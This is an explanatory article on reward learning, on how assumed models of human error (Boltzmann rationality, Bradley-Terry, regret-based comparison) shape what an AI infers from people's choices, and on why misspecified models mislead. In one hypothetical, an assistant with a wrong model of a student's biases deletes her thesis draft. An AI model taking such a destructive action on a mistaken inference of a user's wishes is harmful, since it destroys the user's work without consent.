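# Misspecified models of human error in inferring values from answers

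## What must be assumed to read values from answers

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does or says. It is mainly used so that programmers don't have to write a goal down by hand. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always speak politely. It is extremely hard to write a formula for either goal that a machine could not satisfy in some unintended way. But people make mistakes when they act and when they answer questions, and nothing marks which actions or answers are mistakes. The system therefore has to assume how often people err and in what way, and the same behaviour can imply different values under different assumptions.

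Suppose a travel assistant books flights for a traveller and has no record of whether she cares more about money or about time. Her *reward* (or her values) assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for her. The cheap flight with two stops gets a high number if she cares about money and a low one if she cares about time. Her *policy* is the rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Her *planner* is the rule by which she, with all her biases, turns her reward into her policy. The assistant is the *learner*, which observes her behaviour and has to recover her reward. Nobody can observe the planner directly, so the learner needs a *human model* in its place, which is an assumption about how probable each choice or answer is, given the reward. Many papers call it a behavioural model.

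### One answer and several conclusions

The usual tool for the inference is Bayes' rule, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to the observed actions of an expert. In words:

belief in a reward after the answer ∝ probability of the answer if that reward were the true one × belief in the reward before the answer

The belief before the answer is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. The middle term, the probability of the answer given the reward, is the *likelihood*. It is the human model because it is the only part of the rule that describes how people behave.

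Suppose the assistant starts at 50% for money and 50% for time. It asks the traveller which matters more to her, and she answers "money". If people name their true priority nine times in ten, then out of 100 such travellers, 45 of the 50 who care more about money will say "money", and so will 5 of the 50 who care more about time. Of the 50 who give this answer, 45 mean it, so the assistant's belief that she cares more about money rises from 50% to 90%. If people name their true priority only six times in ten, the counts become 30 and 20, and the same answer raises the belief only to 60%.

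The table adds two more human models and a second starting point. All its numbers are illustrations.

| Assumed human model | "Money" if she cares about money | "Money" if she cares about time | Belief in money, starting from 50% | Belief in money, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right nine times in ten | 90% | 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Right six times in ten | 60% | 40% | 60% | 27% |
| Pure guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
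| Feels she ought to sound thrifty | 90% | 80% | 53% | 22% |

In the last column, an assistant that initially leaned towards thinking the traveller cared about time books the cheap flight under the top row's assumptions and the fast flight under the second row's. In the bottom row, a traveller who cares about money still says so nine times in ten, but her answer carries almost no information because she would probably have said the same thing if she cared about time. An answer is informative to the extent that it is more probable under one reward than under the other.

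The prior is also an assumption, and Ramachandran and Amir discuss several, including one for tasks in which most situations carry a negligible reward. The prior's influence generally fades as answers come in, whereas the assistant applies the human model again to every answer. Under the top row, each "money" answer multiplies the odds in favour of money by 9. Under the second, it multiplies them by 1.5, so the assistant would need six such answers to move as far as it does after one under the top row. Multiplying the odds this way also assumes that errors in different answers are independent. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by including two further assumptions in the human model, that the expert's policy never changes and that the expert is always trying to maximise the reward, never just exploring.

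### Demonstrations, comparisons and direct answers

Learners use three main kinds of data. *Demonstrations* are records of a person doing the task, such as the traveller's past bookings. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person sees two options and picks one as better. *Direct answers* are replies to questions about what the person wants.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations of behaviour in a task of many steps to infer which reward would explain that behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They therefore used the simplest human model, a person who makes no mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir relaxed this assumption by adding a parameter for how confident the learner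 is in the expert's ability to choose well.

Comparisons became prominent with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned a reward that predicted the contractors' choices, and a second learned to act in ways that scored well on that reward. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. Its human model explicitly allows for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the contractor answers uniformly at random. Christiano and colleagues added this assumption because raters make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. Without it, a single mistake on an obvious pair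 would have near-zero probability under the model, and the learner would have to change the reward a lot to explain it.

Developers of language models use the same procedure, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes it, evaluators compare two outputs for the same input, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the reward model then guides the language model's training.

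Even when people state directly what they want, inferring their values from their answers requires a model of how they answer. *VISTA* (2026) is a system that infers a user's values from a few survey questions and updates a probability distribution over those values after each reply. To choose the next question, it has to estimate how someone with given values would answer, and it gets those estimates from statistical models fitted to earlier respondents' answers. If most of those respondents distorted an answer in the same direction, the models include the distortion. This doesn't make them worse at predicting more survey answers, but it may do harm if the aim is to serve what people value.

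Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that reads free-form replies to its own clarifying questions. They write the belief update as Bayes' rule with a "user model" for the likelihood, and say this model has to be reasonably realistic if the assistant is to help actual users. In their experiments they deliberately gave the assistant a user model that differed from the simulated user it talked to, which is a fairer test than letting the two match. However, both were language models with different prompts, and they may differ much less from each other than a language model does from a person.

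Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these kinds of data as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the things the person could have done, though nobody lists them. With an instruction such as "Do not go over the water", they are the sentences the person could have said, and the learner translates each sentence into the robot movements that would fit it. The same likelihood then covers every case. It assumes that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward, which is called Boltzmann rationality. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies this assumption to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops pressed by a person.

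### Random and systematic error

A human model has to specify both how often people err and in which direction. *Random error* sometimes goes one way and sometimes the other, so collecting enough answers cancels it out. Suppose a traveller cares most about time and names that priority six times in ten, with each slip independent of the others. The chance that she says "money" more often than "time" is about one in six over ten answers, but below 2% over a hundred.

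*Systematic error* goes in the same direction each time, so collecting more answers does not average it out. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The usual explanation is the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan even while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The student wanted to finish on time but misjudged how long the work would take.

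A learner whose human model contains only random error has trouble reaching that explanation. It can treat the missed deadline as a slip, but the student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Shah and colleagues point out that an assumption of noisy rationality gives no way to tell these apart. Adding the wrong bias to the model does not help either. If the learner assumes that people overvalue short-term rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. An assistant that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

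The planning fallacy is well documented. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students near the end of their honours theses and asked for their best estimate of when they would submit. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. That average excludes four students who had not finished two semesters later, so the true gap was wider. Fewer than a third of the students met their estimate.

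The students' errors also leaned in one direction. Their average error was 22.6 days ignoring direction, and 21.6 days too early when direction was counted. If the errors had been random, the second number would have been close to zero. The two numbers are close because almost all the error was on the early side. Surveying a thousand such students would give a precise estimate that was still about three weeks too early.

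The predictions still correlated with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A learner that accounted for the bias could add roughly three weeks to each estimate and do fairly well. It would do worse if it treated the estimates as accurate apart from random noise. Asking for cautious estimates did little to help. When Buehler and colleagues asked students for a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, about half still finished later, and the pessimistic dates missed by as many days on average as the students' best estimates had. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their predictions with relevant past experience. The bias therefore depends on how the question is asked, and a human model fitted to one form of question may not apply to another.

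Some errors don't fit neatly under either heading. People often err more on some kinds of question than on others, for instance when two options look alike. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of such errors on simulated robots, using a scripted teacher whose comparisons they corrupted at rates from 10% to 40%. The wrong answers were uniformly random in some runs and in others depended on features of the clips, such as how similar the two were or how much force the robot put through its joints. The learning method under test, RIME, detects and filters out uniform errors. It did markedly worse against some of the feature-dependent errors, and methods with no filter beat it in the majority of settings. On a simulated walking task, however, RIME handled errors tied to joint force more easily than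 uniform ones. The error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much damage the errors do.

### A wrong human model is not a shortage of data

A human model is *misspecified* when it differs from the planner that produced the data. Like a shortage of data, misspecification can leave the learner with the wrong values, but more data can reinforce this error instead of correcting it.

The traveller from the earlier example cares about time, but this time she says "money" six times in ten out of a habit of thrift. The assistant doesn't model this habit. It assumes that people name their true priority six times in ten, whichever priority that is. After ten answers, six of them "money", the assistant puts 69% on money. After a hundred answers, sixty of them "money", it puts the odds for money at more than 3,000 to 1, so the extra ninety answers have made it nearly certain of the wrong value.

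An assistant with a correct human model could infer the traveller's values from the same hundred answers. In that model, a traveller with this habit says "money" 60% of the time if she cares about time and 80% of the time if she cares about money. Her 60 "money" answers match what the model predicts for someone who cares about time, and the odds come out at about 35,000 to 1 in favour of time.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learners in the limit of infinite data, so a shortage of data cannot explain any errors. They separate misspecification from another difficulty, which is that several rewards may produce exactly the same behaviour even under a correct human model. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a small task in which a high reward at any one of three places would explain what the expert does.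 The reward in that task is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it. The problem is worse if the learner must also infer the planner, because behaviour alone cannot reveal both without further assumptions.

Human models in this field are normally misspecified. The common ones assume that a person chooses well apart from some noise, and Skalse and Abate cite observable differences between human data and data generated from those models. Findings from psychology can bring a model closer to real people, but a complete model would require answers to many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate think no realistic model will ever be completely free of error, except possibly in very narrow domains. Researchers therefore need to find out whether a mostly accurate human model yields mostly accurate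 values, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in what the learner takes a person to want.

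## The Boltzmann-rational model of choices and comparisons

Most reward learners model people as Boltzmann-rational. They assume that people tend to choose what is better for them and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Its formula predicts how often a person will err on every possible question.

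### Single choices, comparisons and sequences

The model gives each option a weight of exp(β × reward), where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The probability of choosing an option is its share of the total weight:

P(A) = exp(β × reward of A) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Suppose three flights are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the traveller, and β (beta) is 1. The weights are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so she picks the best flight 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. If beta is 3, she picks the best flight 95% of the time. Beta is known as the rationality parameter because it sets how reliably she picks the best flight. At 0 she picks at random, and her chance of a mistake approaches zero as beta grows. Some papers use its inverse, the *temperature*.

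With only two options, the formula simplifies to a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. The table shows how often a person picks the better option.

| Beta | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
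| 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Each one-unit increase in the difference multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 3.

Many tasks involve several decisions, and early ones limit later ones. If the traveller books each leg of a trip separately, her first flight determines which connections she can catch. For such tasks, the learner replaces the reward of an option with an *action value*, written Q, which is the immediate reward of an action plus the value of the situation it leads to. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × Q).

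Researchers calculate the value of the next situation in two ways. Chan and colleagues average the values of the actions available there, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, studies a version that uses (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(β × Q), where Q is the value of an action. This exceeds the average by the entropy of the person's choice (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) divided by β. Pitis interprets the excess as the value of being able to choose. If a stopover offers two onward flights worth 10 each and β is 1, the stopover is worth 10 under the first rule and 10.7 under the second. A learner using the second rule expects the traveller to favour airports with many good connections, even though she will take only one. Two learners that both assume Boltzmann rationality can therefore infer different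 rewards from the same itinerary.

The second rule belongs to *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ziebart and colleagues developed starting in 2008. If each action has only one possible outcome and later rewards count as much as early ones, the probabilities of the separate steps multiply so that the probability of a whole route is proportional to exp(β × the route's total reward), as if the person had picked the route from a list.

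The name comes from an argument for the formula, one of several justifications that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) includes. Many probability distributions would match what the learner has observed, such as the average price of the traveller's past trips. The learner adopts the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something that the observations don't support. Jeon and colleagues apply this argument to single choices by a *satisficing* person, whose choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the ways of choosing with that average shortfall, and the size of the shortfall determines beta. The argument is a good reason to use the formula when the learner knows only a person's average shortfall, but it is much weaker when psychologists already know something about which mistakes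 people make.

### Luce's choice axiom

An older derivation starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added, a property known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose the traveller picks the cheap flight twice as often as the fast one when those are the only two on sale. If the airline adds a third flight, the odds stay at two to one, so the third flight takes bookings from the first two in proportion to their shares.

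The axiom implies that each option has a fixed weight. Any option can serve as a reference with a weight of 1, and every other option's weight is its odds of being chosen over the reference. Because these odds are the same on every menu, the probability of choosing an option from a menu is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on that menu.

These weights need not be exponential functions of reward. *LESS is More* (2020), which applies the model to robots, obtains the Boltzmann formula by adding the assumption that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward. Pitis derives the exponential from a stronger version of Luce's axiom, in which the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 2, the odds of A over C are the odds for a difference of 3, and they must equal the odds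 of A over B times the odds of B over C. If better options are always more probable, only an exponential function turns sums into products like this, so the odds are exp(β × difference) for some positive β.

The argument needs at least three options. With two, there is no chain of odds to multiply, and any increasing function of the gap would satisfy the axiom. Pitis points out that the argument therefore does not prove the logistic curve for pairwise comparisons, the usual form of human feedback on language models. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that for pairwise choices the classical derivation rests on a different assumption, Luce's product rule, which requires odds to multiply across separate comparisons. For example, if people prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by three to one, the rule implies that they prefer A to C by nine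 to one, which researchers can test on real answers.

Luce meant his axiom as a description of how people choose, but Pitis uses it to say how an artificial agent should choose. Pitis's proof is therefore not evidence that people follow the formula.

### Noise in perceived value

The other main derivation comes from economics and treats mistakes as errors of perception. The person perceives each option's value with random noise added and picks the option that looks best. This is a *random utility* model, and the distribution of the noise determines the choice probabilities.

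The Boltzmann formula follows if the noise has a *Gumbel distribution*, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution has a longer tail on the high side. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) explains that it is convenient because the larger of two independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, and the difference between them follows a logistic distribution.

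A traveller with a beta of 1 is choosing among several flights, including flight A. The highest perceived value among the other flights has Gumbel noise and is centred on the log of their summed weights. She picks A if its perceived value is higher. The difference between the two perceived values follows a logistic distribution, so the probability that she picks A is A's weight divided by the summed weights of all the flights, which is the Boltzmann formula. Doubling the noise halves beta.

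The economist Daniel McFadden developed this approach in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper published in 1974. He states the central result in a later survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, Luce's formula holds if and only if that distribution is Gumbel. Pitis adds, citing a 1977 paper by Yellott, that other distributions are ruled out only when there are at least three options.

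The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a random utility model in 1927 with noise that followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. Models with Gumbel noise and normal noise make almost the same predictions for close comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time under Gumbel noise and 91% under normal noise. Their predictions differ more for easy comparisons. In a chain of five options where each beats the next 75% of the time, the first loses to the last once in 82 comparisons under Gumbel noise and about once in 290 under normal noise.

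Choice probabilities have no simple formula for three or more options if the noise is normally distributed (bell-shaped), though that may seem the more natural assumption. McFadden reported in 1976 that these probabilities took a lot of computation with four or five options and were impractical to compute with more. He found the Gumbel version appealing partly because it was easier to compute, but that isn't evidence about how people choose either.

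McFadden also noted that the noise is ambiguous, because a single person whose perception varies from one choice to the next produces the same statistics as a population of people who never err but want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a project in which the people comparing a language model's outputs agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they all had the same values and the gap in reward was the same for every pair, each of them must have picked the better output about 84% of the time. The same rate of agreement would result if nobody made a mistake and 16% of them preferred the other output. A learner that pools answers from many people and assumes they share one reward treats the minority's values as errors.

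### Why learners adopted it

The formula has a single parameter for error, and a program can calculate its probabilities and their slopes directly. It is also easy to fit when the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of measurable features such as a flight's price and duration. The learner searches for the feature weights that maximize the *log-likelihood*, which is the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices. McFadden notes in his survey that this function is strictly concave, so it has at most one peak, and a program that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower one. Bierlaire credits the proof to McFadden's 1974 paper. The guarantee does not extend to rewards computed by neural networks, although developers use the same formula for them.

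After each comparison, the learner shifts its feature weights towards the features of the chosen option, in proportion to the probability it had given to the opposite answer. Surprising choices therefore move the weights further, and a choice it had given a 5% probability moves them 19 times as far as one it had given 95%.

Another advantage of the model is that it tolerates occasional mistakes. A learner that assumes perfect choice would have to reject the traveller's true reward after one careless booking. Under the Boltzmann model with a beta of 1, a wrong choice across a gap of 1 has a probability of 27%, so it counts against the true reward without ruling it out, and later choices can outweigh it. This tolerance shrinks as the gap grows, and across a gap of 10 the model predicts only one mistake in about 22,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer,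 which keeps the predicted error rate at 5% or more, however obvious the comparison.

Under the Boltzmann model, the frequency of the traveller's mistakes shows how strongly she prefers one flight to the other. If she never erred, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences, because she would always choose the better flight, whether it was slightly or much better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a noisy person can therefore be more informative than a perfectly reliable one. But this only works if people's error rates depend on how much they care. If the traveller errs often because a page is badly laid out, the learner wrongly concludes that she hardly minds which flight she gets.

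### What the model implies about mistakes

The formula rules out many kinds of human error. Whenever beta is positive, the better of two options has a probability above 50%. Under this model, a majority in one direction over enough answers therefore always counts as proof of what the person values. No value of beta can describe the traveller who cares about time but says "money" six times in ten out of thrift, because her probability of saying "time" is 50% when beta is 0 and rises as beta increases.

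The error rate also depends only on the gap in value. Suppose one flight is better than its alternative because it costs less, and the price is in large type. In a second comparison, one flight is better by the same amount because its connection is more reliable, but the traveller would have to look up the airline's record to learn this. The model predicts the same error rate for both comparisons. It also excludes circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say that real preferences are sometimes circular, for instance when different features dominate different comparisons. With three or more options, the model also includes Luce's axiom. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that this axiom gives near-identical options too large a combined share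 of choices.

The learner also treats errors in different answers as independent, so if a rater misreads the instructions and makes the same mistake on a hundred comparisons, the learner counts those answers as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

The usual version also uses the same beta for every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard approach, with beta a fixed measure of how noisy the feedback is overall, and proposes adjusting beta to give less reliable answers less weight. With a fixed beta, a learner can infer a person's priorities in the wrong order. Suppose a more comfortable seat is worth 1.5 to the traveller and a lower fare is worth 1. She answers questions about fares carefully, with a beta of 2, and questions about seats in a hurry, with a beta of 1. She picks the lower fare 88% of the time and the better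 seat 82% of the time. A learner that assumes a beta of 1 for both infers that the fare is worth 2 and the seat 1.5, so it books the cheaper flight with the worse seat. More questions like these would only increase its confidence in this ranking. If the learner also asked her to compare fare and comfort directly, a few answers could expose the error.

### The scale of the reward

Even if all these assumptions hold, the learner cannot infer beta and the reward separately from comparisons. The formula contains only their product, so a careful person with weak preferences looks the same as a careless person with strong ones. These three travellers illustrate the problem.

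| | Gap in value between two flights | Beta | Picks the better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.2 | 1 | 90% |
| Ben | 2.2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Cleo | 1.1 | 1 | 75% |

Ben cares as much as Ana, but his temperature is twice as high. Cleo has the same temperature as Ana but cares half as much. For both, the product of beta and the gap is half of Ana's, so their odds are three to one where hers are nine to one. If every gap in Cleo's reward is half of the matching gap in Ben's, they will give the same pattern of answers to any set of questions. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot identify the scale of the reward. Pitis concludes that claims about the "right" temperature are meaningless unless the scale of the reward is fixed first.

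Most learners set beta to 1, so any difference from the person's actual beta changes the inferred reward instead. Estimating beta requires a calibration task in which the person's reward is already known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes experiments by Ghosal and colleagues (2023) in which estimating beta this way improved reward learning, but says such calibration isn't feasible for most tasks.

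For one person with one beta, the ambiguity is often harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the options unchanged, so an assistant that books the best flight for Cleo would book the same flight for Ben. The ambiguity matters when the learner has to weigh the inferred reward against something else. If Ana and Ben travel together and the assistant adds up their rewards, Ana's wishes count for twice as much as Ben's because she answers more consistently. An assistant that weighs the benefit of a better flight against the nuisance of another question also needs to know how large the benefit is, which it can't infer from comparisons alone.

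### Training language models on comparisons

Developers of language models still use the Bradley-Terry formula. In the standard procedure, as Raheja and Pochhi describe it, developers first train the language model on examples of good responses, then train a reward model (a neural network) on human comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the language model against that reward model.

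The second stage uses the human model. For each comparison, the training program uses the formula, with beta set to 1, to calculate the probability of the rater's choice, then adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

The last stage includes a second penalty, which keeps the language model close to its first-stage version. It is proportional to the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The symbol β often denotes the size of this penalty as well as the rationality parameter, but the two are different quantities. Pitis shows that the scale of the learned reward and the size of the penalty matter only through their ratio, so the scale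 ambiguity affects this stage too. The learned gaps shrink if raters become more careless, or if careful raters have weaker preferences, and in either case the same penalty keeps the language model closer to where it started.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For any reward, a formula gives the policy that best balances the reward against the KL penalty. DPO inverts this formula to express a response's reward in terms of how much more probable the response has become since the first stage. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO removes the errors of a separate reward model but keeps the assumption that comparisons come from underlying scores. Of the seven training methods they compare, four use Bradley-Terry, including DPO and the standard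 procedure.

One of the others, *identity preference optimization*, addresses DPO's tendency to overfit unanimous answers. If raters always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula keeps fitting better as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so no finite gap gives the best fit. Identity preference optimization aims for a fixed gap instead.

Researchers also use Bradley-Terry to simulate the people in their experiments. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use comparisons to correct hand-written rewards. They adopt Bradley-Terry as the standard assumption, and they ask about complete runs of a task instead of short segments to reduce problems with a misspecified human model. In their tests, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.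 However, they also used a Bradley-Terry model to generate the answers, which guaranteed that the learner's human model had the correct form. The tests fairly measure how efficiently the method uses such answers, but they can't show how it would perform with people who make other kinds of mistakes.

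## How people's choices depart from the model, and what has been proposed instead

Researchers have tested several of the Boltzmann model's assumptions on people. Where an assumption failed, they mostly kept the exponential formula and changed its inputs, such as which options count as separate or which quantity the person compares.

### Near-duplicate options

A choice between near-identical flights illustrates Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom. Suppose a traveller values a direct flight and a one-stop flight equally, so she takes each half the time. The airline then adds two more one-stop flights, leaving ten minutes apart. The Boltzmann model treats all four flights as separate and equally good, so it predicts that she will take the direct flight only 25% of the time. If she still takes it half the time and splits the rest evenly, she takes it three times as often as each one-stop flight.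 A learner that assumes a beta of 1 then infers that the direct flight is better by ln 3, or about 1.1, although she values the flights equally.

Robots that learn from demonstrations constantly face this problem because movements vary continuously, so almost every path has near-duplicates, and some paths have many more than others. *LESS is More* reports a test on 80 people, who chose routes across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had two equally long routes, one on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group had the same two routes plus two more of the same length on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

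The alternative model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), predicts that the share should stay at 47.5%. It divides each option's weight by a measure of how crowded the option's surroundings are:

probability of an option ∝ exp(reward) / total similarity between the option and all the options, itself included

The similarity between two options falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. In the grid study, the left route had a total similarity of 1 and each of the three right-hand routes had 3, so the right-hand routes together counted as one option. An earlier rule by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues grouped options that share an attribute exactly, and LESS extends this to options with similar features.

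The second group had only 37 people after exclusions. Their choices differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, a sample this small could confirm the LESS prediction only to within about 16 percentage points. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

The choice of model also affects what a learner infers. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration is weak evidence in a crowded region, because many similar paths would have served as well, and strong evidence in a sparse one. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, learners recovered the reward better when the demonstrations came from the model they assumed. LESS did worse when the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, so it helps only if people behave as it predicts.

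*LESS is More* also describes an experiment in which 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. A robot can't list every possible movement, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. On the laptop task, with samples of 100 or fewer, the LESS learner's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less from one sample to the next than the Boltzmann learner's. When the learners pooled all 12 demonstrations, the LESS learner's conclusions varied more than the Boltzmann learner's. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the experiment could measure how consistent the conclusions were but not how accurate.

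### Outcomes and decisions in short clips

People comparing clips of behaviour are usually modelled as judging each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. This leaves out where the clip starts and ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a speeding car. One ends just before the car hits a brick wall. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward, while the crash happens after the first clip ends.

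Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret of a clip = sum over its steps of (value of the situation − value of the action taken)

Both values assume that every later action is the best one. A clip with only best actions has a regret of 0, and any other clip has a positive regret. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is then the same logistic function as before, with the regret of B minus the regret of A in place of the gap in reward.

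Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step and is four steps from its destination. In clip A it drives two steps closer, and in clip B two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer each clip 50% of the time. Clip A has a regret of 0. Clip B uses two steps and leaves the van six steps away, so the trip will take eight steps instead of four, and the regret is 4. With a beta of 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer clip A 98% of the time.

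Knox and colleagues tested the two models in a game like this. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and taught them the rewards as sums of money: 50 dollars for reaching the destination, a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

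Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Guessing scores 0.69, the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These scores correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Some participants answered "same", and no model can beat guessing on those answers, but the regret model still left most of the variation unexplained. There is firmer evidence that people look beyond the rewards in the clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed relative to where it had started.

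Better prediction also led to better learned behaviour in this game. Knox and colleagues trained learners on subsets of the answers and checked the resulting policies against the true reward. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models always produced one. The partial return model did so only with a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without that batch, its policy was worse than driving at random.

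The partial return model depends only on the difference between two clips' total rewards. Raising every step's reward by the same amount doesn't change that difference when the clips are equally long, so a learner can't tell from comparing them whether the van gets −1 or +1 for each step. The van should reach its destination as quickly as possible if the reward is −1, but should never arrive if it is +1. Regret depends on which actions are best, so it changes when the rewards shift.

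The regret model makes strong assumptions. One is that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely where they lack expertise. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, so their test was not easy for the model. When luck is involved, the model also assumes that people judge the decision instead of its result. Someone who prefers a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of a person saving the money would violate this assumption. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the result.

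If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learner mistakes each action's shortfall for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mistake. An action's shortfall is zero if it is the best one and negative otherwise, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest learned reward will still act well, which makes the mistake easy to miss. But the learned rewards do not describe what the person values. A step towards the destination has a reward of −1 for the van, but the learner gives it 0, and would give the same step less than 0 on a map with a shortcut in another direction.

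Newer data support the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people with no training again tended to follow it in the delivery game. In a second game, about a spaceship, the regret model fitted the untrained group's choices better than partial return fitted the choices of a group taught to use it. Each group had only ten people, and the research team overlaps with the one behind the 2022 study, so this is not an independent replication.

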